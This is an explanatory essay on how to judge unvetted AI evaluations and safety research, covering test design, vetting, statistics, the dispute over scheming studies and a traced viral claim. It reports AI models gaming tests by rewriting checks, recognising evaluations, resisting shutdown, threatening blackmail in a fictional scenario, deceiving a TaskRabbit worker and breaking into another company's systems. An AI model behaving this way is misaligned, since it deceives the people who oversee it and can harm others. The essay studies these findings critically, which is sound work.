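# Judging the reliability of unvetted AI evaluations and safety research

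## Where AI evaluations come from and which of them anyone has checked

An AI evaluation is a test, with a reported result, of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A tester gives the system a series of questions or situations and scores its responses. Companies use the scores when deciding whether to release a model, and the European Union's AI Act refers to standard tests in several provisions. Most people who rely on a score never run the test. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that users commonly take the published figure as it stands, partly because doing so requires no computing power. Often nobody outside the author's organisation has looked at the work first.

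Each score depends on many choices. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides an evaluation into parts that include the ability being tested, the task, the exact system and its settings, the inputs, the criteria for a good answer and the metric that turns answers into a number. The settings include which tools the model may use and how much computing power it may use. Changing one of these settings may change the same model's score.

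A capability test measures what a system can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simple one in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Its testers hide a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers, inside a simulated computer system and tell the model to find it. The model has to break in, for example by exploiting a security flaw, and passes if it returns the right sequence. A pass is good evidence of hacking skill, provided that the model did not cheat. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, because better tools or instructions might have brought it out. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for trying to get a model to show its full ability. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI staff wrote that they had a long way to go before they could claim to elicit a model's full ability.

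A propensity test measures what a system tends to do when it could act in more than one way. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes ordinary programming exercises and changes the automatic checks so that they contradict the written instructions. In the paper's example, the instructions ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, but a check passes only if the program reports that 7 is not prime. The researchers told each model to put the instructions first. A program that follows them must fail the check, so any pass means that the model cheated, for instance by rewriting the check.

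A system can have a capability but little propensity to use it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates well but is less likely to succeed at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. A test of either capability or propensity can also have low construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability or tendency its makers claim it measures. For example, a model that finds the flag by looking up a solution on the internet has shown that it can search, but not that it has the ability the testers wanted to measure. Every model in AISI's analysis tried to cheat some of the time.

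### Who publishes evaluations, and who checks them

Vetting means that someone other than the author checks a result or its source before readers rely on it. An unvetted source's work has had no such check and may be good or bad. Vetting is separate from the tester's independence from the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) sets out a spectrum from first-party evaluation (in-house) through second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent). People in the field often use "third-party" more loosely, to include testers under contract to the developer.

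Developers test their own models and usually publish the results at release in a report called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with an earlier one, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had itself judged to pose very low alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its makers' intentions). Many people may check a system card before it is published, but most or all of them work for the company that wants to sell the model.

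Developers' incentives affect what they leave out of their reports. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers issued with new models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on how fully they reported tests for social harms such as bias and privacy leaks. On a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to make sense of the result), the developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outsiders' evaluations 2.64. The gap is real, but the method favors the outsiders, because the team admitted only peer-reviewed papers from its search for outside studies and counted a developer's silence on a topic as zero. The scores also measure how much detail a source gives, not whether the test was sound. The team's interviews are better evidence of motive. One person at a for-profit developer said that such tests often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business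 metrics, or if regulation forces us".

Some developers now bring in an outsider to check their safety work. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the experiments OpenAI had used to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make one of its downloadable models, and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI set the scope of the review and had to approve METR's account of it. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, but published its review on 12 March, a month after the version it reviewed, so anyone who used the report in February was relying on an unvetted source.

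Government institutes check their own work with some care. AISI's staff read the records of test runs by hand for every capability evaluation they publish, to check that cheating has not inflated the scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, and warned that its tools could have missed others. Such self-checking does not count as vetting in the sense used here, although it may catch more errors than a hurried outside review. The institutes have no model to sell, but their staff want influence over policy and continued access to models before release, which companies mostly allow voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, described the consequence for outside testers generally in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "you have to stay on their good side".

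Nonprofit evaluators are in much the same position. METR is best known for its "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a contract that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the write-up. METR understood the approval to cover only confidential information, and the review changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public material, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI's reviewers worked for a company with a stake in the results, and they were checking for confidential information rather than errors.

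A nonprofit also has to raise money. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes METR's study of catastrophic risk as the most rigorous independent assessment to date. That may be true, but METR's income depends partly on people believing it. The amount of checking also varies within an organisation. METR's *Notes*, for example, is labelled "rough/unpolished" and sends readers elsewhere for the main research.

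Companies that sell testing or security have the most obvious financial interest, since they depend on fees and on investors who expect those fees to grow. One of them, Irregular, has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million in venture capital, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Readers can seldom find out how, or whether, anyone checks these companies' work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a survey of the field with proposals for reform, reports that outside evaluators typically work under confidential, one-off contracts, and that system cards often omit the method and sometimes the evaluator's name. A firm that wants another contract has a reason not to embarrass its client and an equally good reason to tell the public that AI needs more testing.

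Academics usually release a paper first as a preprint, a version made public before peer review, which may come months later or never. The number of preprints keeps growing. The study by Reuel and colleagues was unvetted when it appeared as a preprint in November 2025, but had been vetted by the time it appeared in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Academics have an incentive to report striking results, which help them win citations, jobs and grants. Some also have a conflict of interest, a tie that could bias their evaluation or appear to. One of the three people who wrote *ImpossibleBench* works at Anthropic, and the paper compares Anthropic's models with a competitor's.

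Leaderboards are public tables that rank models by score. Software often produces the scores, and methods differ between leaderboards. The host gains visitors and standing. The companies at the top get free advertising, which gives them a reason to train their models on the test. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that when every model scores 95%, the models could have been trained on the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists gaming and saturation (top models scoring near the maximum) among the common problems with new tests.

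Forum posts and social media normally get no check before publication, and the author's reward is attention. Some posts are still good. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range of its time-horizon chart, where the leading models fell in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could train towards them, perhaps without meaning to. But accuracy does not determine how much attention a post gets. Latent Space (2026), a podcast on AI engineering, noted that METR's chart drew millions of views on social media, while corrections from the people who made it drew 69,000.

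### Unvetted, low-quality and wrong

A result is unvetted if nobody but its authors has checked it, low-quality if they produced or reported it poorly, and wrong if it is false. A result can be any one of these without being the others, though people often treat the three words as one accusation.

The study by Reuel and colleagues was unvetted in November 2025, and a conference has since published it. Acceptance gave outsiders more information about the study but did not affect whether its scores were sound.

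On *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set and 2.9% in another. In a third set, changing only the wording of the instructions lowered its rate from 92% to 1%. A post announcing that "GPT-5 cheats 76% of the time" would be a bad report of a correct figure, because readers could not tell that the figure comes from one set of tasks and one set of instructions.

METR reported its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol well, but at most one of its three estimates of the model's time horizon can be near the truth. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating: about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR published all three, explained why they differed, and told readers that none was a robust measurement. AISI had a smaller problem of this kind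 when a configuration error made one of its hacking tests impossible to solve, so failing that test would not have reflected the model's skill.

Readers can decide whether to trust an unvetted result based on who published it (source-level judgement) or how it was obtained and reported (result-level judgement). Source-level judgement is fast, takes no expertise, and is usually the only practical option for most people. But someone who never believes forum posts would have missed the point about the 14 tasks, and someone who always believes METR might not have gone looking for it. Result-level judgement would have meant opening METR's task data and counting.

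### Why the question is pressing now

In autumn 2026 governments and companies gave outside evaluators a much larger role. At the end of September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI division and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that it commits them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledge followed a run of incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

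Evaluators themselves say that their science is not ready to be relied on this heavily. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to get results that mean much outside the exact settings of the test. Anka Reuel, lead author of the study of developers' reports, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that systems that act on their own, or together, add new sources of variation. "It's a mess," Reuel said. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, said that transparency in the field is quite poor.

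Evaluators also have little time. The nonprofit SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time available.

The models have also become harder to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned in February that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 so often remarked that it was being tested that the results could not provide reliable evidence of its alignment.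 In November, three researchers writing in METR's notes compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart.

Evaluations are still useful. Stosz told NPR that they remain among the best evidence the industry has about safety, and Mallen thinks they give fairly strong grounds for concluding that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. But a careful result and a careless one can look alike to an outsider, and if more evaluators are hired, outsiders still need a way to judge those evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. The article includes a disclosure that the company Desai runs sells accredited AI assurance.

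Researchers, editors and officials have five main ways to decide whom and what to believe. The first is to examine the result itself, regardless of who published it. The second is to publish lists, either a blacklist of sources that readers are advised not to trust or an approved list of sources that have met set conditions. The third, traditional in academia, is peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper, usually before publication. The fourth is to apply consensus criteria, which are conditions for good work that a varied group of experts has agreed on through a stated procedure. The fifth is to vet the evaluator through rules on independence and through accreditation, in which an authorised body formally recognises that an organisation is competent to do a kind of test.

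## Judging the result itself, whoever published it

If testers gave the model a fair chance to succeed, graded its answers correctly and compared it with something suitable, their result is worth as much whether they are anonymous bloggers or a government institute. The author's name is at best a clue to the quality of the work, and readers who can inspect the work don't need it.

A publisher's reputation also misleads in both directions, as METR's three incompatible estimates and the forum post about its 14 tasks showed. Checking the method, for example by counting the tasks, tells a reader roughly how much to discount the result and what would improve it. It also gives newcomers without a reputation a hearing.

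Judging the result itself depends on the report being honest and fairly complete. Reading the methods closely won't expose invented data, and developers often withhold the most important evidence.

### Seven questions for a reader

Most of what can go wrong falls under seven questions, which work best in this order:

1. What exactly does the author claim?
2. Does the test measure that?
3. How hard did the testers push the model?
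4. What did they compare the result with?
5. Could the model have seen the answers in training?
6. Who or what graded the answers, and how accurately?
7. Does the conclusion go further than the data?

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, reduces the task to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. A claim too vague to test fails on the first question, and readers can reject it without statistics. The guide separates a criterion, which testers can measure directly (such as accuracy in arithmetic), from a construct, which they can't (such as intelligence). If a model adds up correctly, its developer can fairly claim that it works as a calculator, but the same test is poor evidence that it is intelligent. The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark (a fixed test that many people use to compare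 models) of hard science questions. High GPQA scores show only that a model can answer questions of this kind, but people often cite them as proof that it can reason.

A model's score on a safety test may rise merely because the model has become more capable, since more capable models do better on most tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, extracted a common factor of general capability from models' benchmark scores and found that many safety benchmarks largely track it. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only training a bigger model.

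Tests that mix several skills are also hard to interpret. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that about 61% test composite skills, according to the technology news site The Decoder. For example, an agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out tasks on its own, has to recognise what the user wants and produce output in the right format. A low score doesn't show which of the two it got wrong.

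The test setup can affect a score as much as the choice of model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports tests in which Epoch AI, a research group, ran the same models under different conditions. Changing only the scaffold, the software that controls a model and gives it tools, moved GPT-5's score on a programming benchmark by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The choice of hosting company made a bigger difference. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on a version of GPQA through some hosts and below 40% through others, because of faults such as empty or cut-off answers. If a report leaves out the settings, tools and number of attempts, a reader can't tell how far the score falls short of what the model can do.

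A score also needs a baseline for comparison. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%. Other baselines are harder to foresee. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. A score of 45% on those tasks would show very little. When two models are compared, both need to be tested on the same questions. The Decoder notes that OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 problems in one programming benchmark when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score 67% if the missing 23 counted as failures, a large enough difference to change a close ranking.

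A model's training data may have included the test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it usually inflates scores. A reader can check whether the test was public before the developer trained the model, and whether the score drops when testers reword the questions. Contamination can also make a model look worse. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, a forum post, reports that the models Qwen 3 and Llama 3 broke the rules significantly more often on a widely circulated safety prompt and on close equivalents of it. A tester who relied on that prompt would have overestimated how often the models break the rules in general.

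Somebody or something then has to grade the answers, and often the grader is another AI model. Reports may give only the percentage of answers on which two graders agreed, which is misleading when most answers deserve the same grade. Suppose that two graders each mark 95% of answers "safe" and 5% "unsafe", at random. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of answers without reading any. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which gives the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

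κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two graders agree on 91% of answers, kappa is (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05. Caban cites a real study in which a program that graded by searching for matching text did just as badly, with a kappa of 0.049 against human graders. In the same study, a single AI grader reached 0.567, a panel of three did worse at 0.432, and two humans reached 0.835 with each other.

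Sometimes the work is sound but the author concludes too much from it. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, gives the example of a paper by Anthropic researchers, who measured how consistent models' answers were over repeated attempts at the same problem. The errors were more scattered on harder problems. The researchers predicted that future AI systems would sometimes cause industrial accidents through erratic behaviour, but would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Kinne accepts the measurements. But the method needs problems with known right answers, and Kinne points out that the failures that worry regulators happen in open-ended settings, where there may be no right answer. The prediction might still come true, but results from problems with known answers are weak evidence for it.

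### How much a score can prove

Suppose one model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly and another answers 75%. A different 200 questions would have produced slightly different scores, and the standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For the gap between the two models, it is √(0.70 × 0.30/200 + 0.75 × 0.25/200), or about 4.5 percentage points. The 5-point gap is therefore about 1.1 standard errors, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. With 2,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, so the same gap is about 3.5 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about once in 2,500 tries.

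This calculation treats the two scores as independent samples. In practice both models usually answer the same questions, in which case only the questions that exactly one model gets right can show which is better. Suppose the higher-scoring model got ten questions right that the other missed, and missed none that the other got right. Chance would produce a split that lopsided about once in 500 times, so the five-point gap is strong evidence even with 200 questions. If the split were 30 to 20, the gap would still be five points, but chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in five. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the testers publish results for each question.

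A standard error reflects only the random variation from sampling the questions. It doesn't account for a poor scaffold or a bad grader, either of which can change a score by more than the gap between leading models.

A small sample can also mislead when it contains no failures. Suppose a model refuses all of 100 dangerous requests. If its true failure rate were 3%, the chance of 100 refusals in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the test therefore rules out only failure rates of about 3% or more, and a rate just below that would still produce nearly 30,000 failures in a million such requests. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this limit. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the requests would have to resemble the ones that real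 users make.

A model's failure on a test is also weaker evidence than a pass, as with AISI's hidden flag, because the test can miss an ability that the model has. In an invented example, a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a certain cyberattack. A model that can will pass the test 60% of the time, and one that can't will still pass 2% of the time through luck or cheating. After a pass, the chance that the model has the ability is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.02), or 97%. After a failure, the chance is still 0.40/(0.40 + 0.98), or 29%.

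Better elicitation narrows the difference. If the test brought out the ability 95% of the time, a failure would lower the chance to about 5%. A developer's statement that it found no dangerous ability is therefore weak evidence unless the developer explains how hard it looked. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) proposed that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that the testers considered all the relevant threats and elicited the model's full ability. They think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions. Even so, stating the assumptions lets readers dispute them.

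### How well published tests do

Reviews of the field suggest that many tests would do badly on the seven questions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only for predefined risks, and two looked for wholly unforeseen ones. In 143 (68%), testers judged single exchanges, although people often have long conversations with chatbots. The main or only result in 166 (79%) was a pass/fail rate, so a mildly rude answer could count as much as instructions for making a weapon. Only 36 distinguished degrees of harm, and the makers of only 14 gave a principled reason for their scale. The makers of 94% acknowledged uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer, but few gave confidence intervals.

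Yu and colleagues also combined failure rates with estimates of how often people make each kind of request, and found that systems with similar benchmark scores could differ about tenfold in the risk they pose. They conclude that current benchmarks are an inadequate basis for declaring a system safe to release. Their figures support this conclusion, but the benchmarks may be good enough for narrower claims. For example, a test of known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, still measures resistance to them. The percentages also give an obscure benchmark the same weight as a famous one.

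Estimates of how common serious faults are vary widely. According to Stanford University's *Researchers work to squash ‘fantastic bugs’ hidden in AI benchmarks* (2025), a team that reviewed thousands of benchmarks found that 5% could have serious flaws. Of the ten agent benchmarks in the study Caban cites, seven had flawed tasks and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Agent benchmarks are more complicated, so more can go wrong, but much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted as a flaw.

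*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission, covers about 100 studies from the previous ten years. The problems they report include contamination, poor documentation, failure to separate real differences from noise, and developers who game the results. Because the review gathered studies that discuss shortcomings, it is a good catalogue of what goes wrong but can't show how often. It is more useful for understanding causes. Commercial and competitive pressures encourage developers to seek record scores, and a developer who finds a fault in a test that its own model tops has little reason to publicise it.

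Caban examined how 55 papers on testing agents checked their graders, and found that 26 reported no measure of inter-rater agreement that corrects for chance. Three AI models from different companies then classified the same papers, and their classifications on this point largely matched Caban's, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa) of 0.83. Some of the 26 papers used a fixed rule to grade, so they had no second grader to compare, although the rule itself could still be wrong.

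Caban's more striking finding is that about 80% of the papers used a measure that was unsuitable, incomplete or missing, but this figure is less reliable. The four raters' estimates ranged from 61% to 84%, and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.55). Caban also chose papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so neither figure describes the field as a whole. The paper is unusually open about these limits. A reader who looked only at the 80% figure would miss its best-supported finding.

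Caban also argues that faults compound from one stage of a test to the next. In some agent tests, one model writes the tasks, another plays the user and a third gives the grades. If these stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of what the test should measure, the final score preserves at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban offers the formula as a rule of thumb. The product is hard to interpret because the three percentages would in practice come from different kinds of measurement, but careful grading still can't make up for bad tasks.

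Safety may not be a single quality, so a model that ranks high on one test may rank low on another. Li (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, catalogued 40 benchmarks and checked whether models' rankings matched across different dimensions of safety. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.10, no more than chance would produce. A comparison of only a few models could miss real agreement. Still, anyone who reads that a model ranks first for safety should find out which test was used, and shouldn't expect the model to do well on others.

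### The dispute over scheming tests

In July 2025 twelve researchers at AISI raised many of these questions about research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a model's makers didn't intend. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence that apes could combine words. Herb Terrace, who had similar hopes for a chimpanzee named Nim, recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of repeated demands for an orange.

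Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers who study scheming in AI also rely too much on anecdotes. In a well-known story from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and posed as a blind person to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Nobody has published the full exchange, so readers can't tell whether the researcher also hinted that the model should lie.

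A second complaint is that many studies lack a control, a comparison that would rule out a more ordinary explanation. One chess study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which may just be bad moves. Its finding that the model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games is hard to explain innocently. In another study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and they did. The researchers warned governments about models that hide their abilities, but the models might only have been following instructions.

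The AISI team also describes a useful control for experiments in which a model is told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down. The model sometimes resists the shutdown. Researchers could create the same conflict with nothing at stake by telling a model to recommend one dessert, then telling it that another is better. If the model wavered just as often over desserts, its resistance to shutdown would be weak evidence of a drive to survive.

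Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* includes some of the replies from the researchers under criticism. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to being grouped with weaker work, though the AISI team had credited a paper led by Greenblatt with a strong control. Sören Mindermann, who worked on an Anthropic study that the AISI team criticised, said the criticisms apply more selectively than a quick reading suggests. The AISI team also says this in its paper, which supports its criticisms with examples instead of counting how many studies have each fault.

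In the Anthropic study, models threatened blackmail when given access to a fictional person's emails, which revealed both a plan to shut the model down and an extramarital affair. Summerfield and colleagues object that the researchers had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the team did this on purpose. When a model proposed emailing the chief executive, the team added a line saying the chief executive was on a plane. Lynch wanted to create a shocking demonstration to educate people about the risks, and pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced.

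Lynch's defence works for the claim that a model can resort to blackmail. One clear case proves that, and testers looking for possible failures don't need a control group. The defence doesn't work for a claim about how likely blackmail is in ordinary use, because testers can get a model to do almost anything if they push hard enough. Much of the press coverage left readers with this stronger claim about likelihood. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, said the team had been very open about the artificial setup, and that researchers aren't necessarily to blame for misreadings.

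The critics' objection to words such as "pretending" and "willing" is less convincing. Deceiving people means trying to make them believe something false, so researchers can hardly study deception without mentioning beliefs and aims. The AISI team also remarks that most of the papers were written by a small, close-knit group who expect very powerful AI soon. This judgement about the source may be a good reason to read the papers closely, but it has no bearing on whether a given experiment had a control.

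Politicians and commentators drew stronger conclusions from the critique than its authors did. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, cited it as evidence that the method was designed to grab headlines. Summerfield and colleagues had written that they wanted better experiments because they take the risks seriously. *ImpossibleBench*, published later that year, comes closer to what they asked for because it varied the instructions and measured the effect on cheating.

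### Tracing the claim that 94% of papers rely on six benchmarks

In January 2026, a claim spread online that 94% of 2,847 AI safety papers published between 2020 and 2024 relied on the same six benchmarks. Blockchain.News' *AI Safety Research 2024* (2026) reported the claim on 14 January and added that changing one line of code could produce record scores on all six without making a model any safer. The article credits a post on X by God of Prompt, an account that shares tips on writing instructions for AI models.

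Blockchain.News published at least six more articles about this account's posts, all timed at 9:15 or 9:16 that morning. Seven articles might look like corroboration, but they have a single origin and they contradict one another:

- Blockchain.News' *AI Safety Research in 2026* (2026) gives the number of papers as 2,487, with two digits swapped.
- Blockchain.News' *AI Safety Research Exposed* (2026) at one point dates the analysis to January 2024, when researchers had yet to write most of that year's papers.
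- Blockchain.News' *AI Benchmark Overfitting Crisis* (2026) attributes the 94% to unnamed Stanford researchers in 2023, and applies it to AI papers at leading conferences, not to safety papers.
- Blockchain.News' *AI Safety Research Faces Challenges* (2026) extends the period to early 2026 without changing the number of papers.

The articles also differ on what the six benchmarks are. They name ten in total, several of which test general language ability and have little to do with safety.

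The next step is to look for the study itself. None of the articles points to a paper, a list of the 2,847 papers or any code, and searches of preprint servers, the web and news sites turn up nothing with these figures. A review of safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues appeared the same month and also contains the figure 94%, but there it is the share of benchmarks whose makers acknowledge uncertainty. A hurried reader could mistake that review for the missing study.

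A reader can check whether the claim is plausible without the data. All the articles that list benchmarks include TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) was presented at a conference in May 2022, and Blockchain.News dates the benchmark's first appearance to 2021, so no paper from 2020 could have used it. If the claim means that 94% of the papers used all six benchmarks, every safety paper from before TruthfulQA must be among the remaining 6%, or 171 papers. If it means that 94% used at least one of the six, the dates are less of a problem, but nearly every safety paper would have to involve a benchmark, and a good deal of safety research doesn't need one.

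The forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* is a survey that readers can check. It used an AI model to sort 2,328 safety papers into 17 areas, including interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and methods for supervising models. The sorting was based on titles and abstracts and surely contains mistakes, but readers can look for them because the post provides the instructions given to the model, the data and a searchable list of the papers. A reader who judged only by the type of source would have treated both surveys alike, since neither was vetted.

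Some of the account's complaints may well be right. Blockchain.News' *AI Research Trends* (2026) relays the account's story of an unnamed researcher who tried 47 versions of a method and published only the four that improved the score on TruthfulQA. Nobody can check the story, but trying that many versions does make a chance improvement likely. If each of 47 useless versions independently has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, the chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.95⁴⁷, or about 91%.

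A reader may conclude that somebody posted the 94% figure and that nobody has shown where it came from. It could still be true, but there is no reason to believe it over any other number, and writing "reportedly" in front of it wouldn't help. Anyone who wants to argue that researchers tune their work to tests can cite Fernandez-Llorca's review, which rests on studies readers can look up.

### Readers without the time, skill or access

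The main objection to judging results this way is that few people can do it. A journalist or a minister's adviser may come across dozens of results a week and can't check each one. Most readers lack the experience to decide whether a scaffold was good enough. Even experts often have no access to the model or the test questions, and testers have good reason to keep the questions private, because published questions can end up in a model's training data.

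Much bad work fails on simple points, however, and Caban's study offers some indirect evidence about which checks a non-specialist could manage. The four raters agreed closely when the answer was in the paper, such as which measure of agreement it reported. They agreed much less on whether that measure suited the design. Only one of the four was human, so the comparison with ordinary readers is loose. Still, the result suggests that readers could check the page for a link to the study, the number of questions or trials, the comparison and the settings. Agreed reporting standards would make these easier to find. The 94% claim fails the first check, as does any post that gives a percentage without a source. A company that announces "no failures" without giving the number of trials fails the second.

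Readers can also have an AI model look through a paper for them, with some care. Caban required the AI raters to quote the sentence behind each verdict, then searched the papers for the quotations. Between 8% and 10% weren't there. A reader can catch this kind of error in seconds by searching the paper for the quotation.

A short checklist is better at filtering out bad work than at identifying good work. A report can include everything on the list and still describe a test with a weak scaffold or a careless grader. Readers who can't detect those faults have to rely on someone who can.

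## Published lists of sources to avoid or to trust

Readers who lack the time or skill to check a result can rely on a published list of sources that someone else has already checked and either approved or blacklisted. This spares readers from repeating one another's work. If it takes a day to find out how an evaluator operates and 500 people need to know, publishing the answer saves 499 days of work. But if the answer is wrong, all 500 people may rely on it.

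Lists can also make private knowledge public. Researchers tell each other whose results tend not to hold up, but few want to say so in print about someone who may later review their grant application. Newcomers don't hear these conversations, so they tend to judge work by the organisation's size and fame. A public list also gives sources more reason to avoid poor work. One reader who quietly stops trusting a source does it little harm, but the source can lose customers if a list that employers and funders consult warns against it.

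The best-documented blacklist comes from academic publishing, where a librarian named Jeffrey Beall ran one for five years.

### Beall's list of "predatory" journals

Academic journals used to earn most of their money from subscriptions. Open-access journals are free to read, and many charge authors a fee for each accepted article, so they earn more by accepting more. Some publishers took the fees and promised peer review but did little or none, and Beall called them predatory. *Identifying predatory or pseudo-journals*, Laine and Winker's 2017 guidance for the World Association of Medical Editors, cites an estimate that such journals published 420,000 articles in 2014, up from 53,000 in 2010.

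Beall worked at the University of Colorado Denver. He recalled in *What I learned from predatory publishers* that in 2008 and 2009 he began to get spam inviting him to write for new library science journals he had never heard of. He printed the emails, sorted them and put a short list of the publishers on a blog. In January 2012 he moved to a new blog, *Scholarly Open Access*. Five years later his lists named 1,155 publishers and 1,294 individual journals.

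For a while Beall also kept a "Watchlist" for borderline cases, but he found that people who used it treated it no differently from the main list. This matters for anyone planning a graded list, because labelling a source "not sure" may do as much damage as accusing it outright.

Beall published more than two dozen criteria, based partly on codes of conduct from publishers' and editors' associations, and revised them twice. Some describe deception, such as naming scholars as editors without their permission or inventing an "impact factor", a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. Others, such as light copy-editing, no plan for preserving articles, or an editorial board drawn from one region, could equally describe a journal that is new or short of money. A few, such as boastful advertising, have little to do with honesty. An honest journal with a small budget in Lagos or Dhaka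 might have met several of the criteria.

Laine and Winker say that Beall wrongly listed some legitimate journals and publishers, particularly from low- and middle-income countries, and that he didn't state which criteria he had applied to a given journal. This omission made wrong listings harder to correct, because publishers couldn't rebut an unspecified charge and readers couldn't check it. Publishing the general criteria helped only a little. Beall wrote that some publishers assessed themselves against the criteria and always found that they met none.

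Critics also accused Beall of bias against open access, and his 2017 essay gives them some support. It describes predatory publishers as the biggest threat to science since the Inquisition, and the wider open-access movement as a campaign in need of an enemy. Strong opinions don't make an entry wrong, and Beall was right that a publisher paid for each acceptance has a conflict of interest. But when he gave no reasons for an entry, readers had to rely on his judgement alone, so his opinions mattered more than if he had shown the evidence.

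### How a journal could appeal

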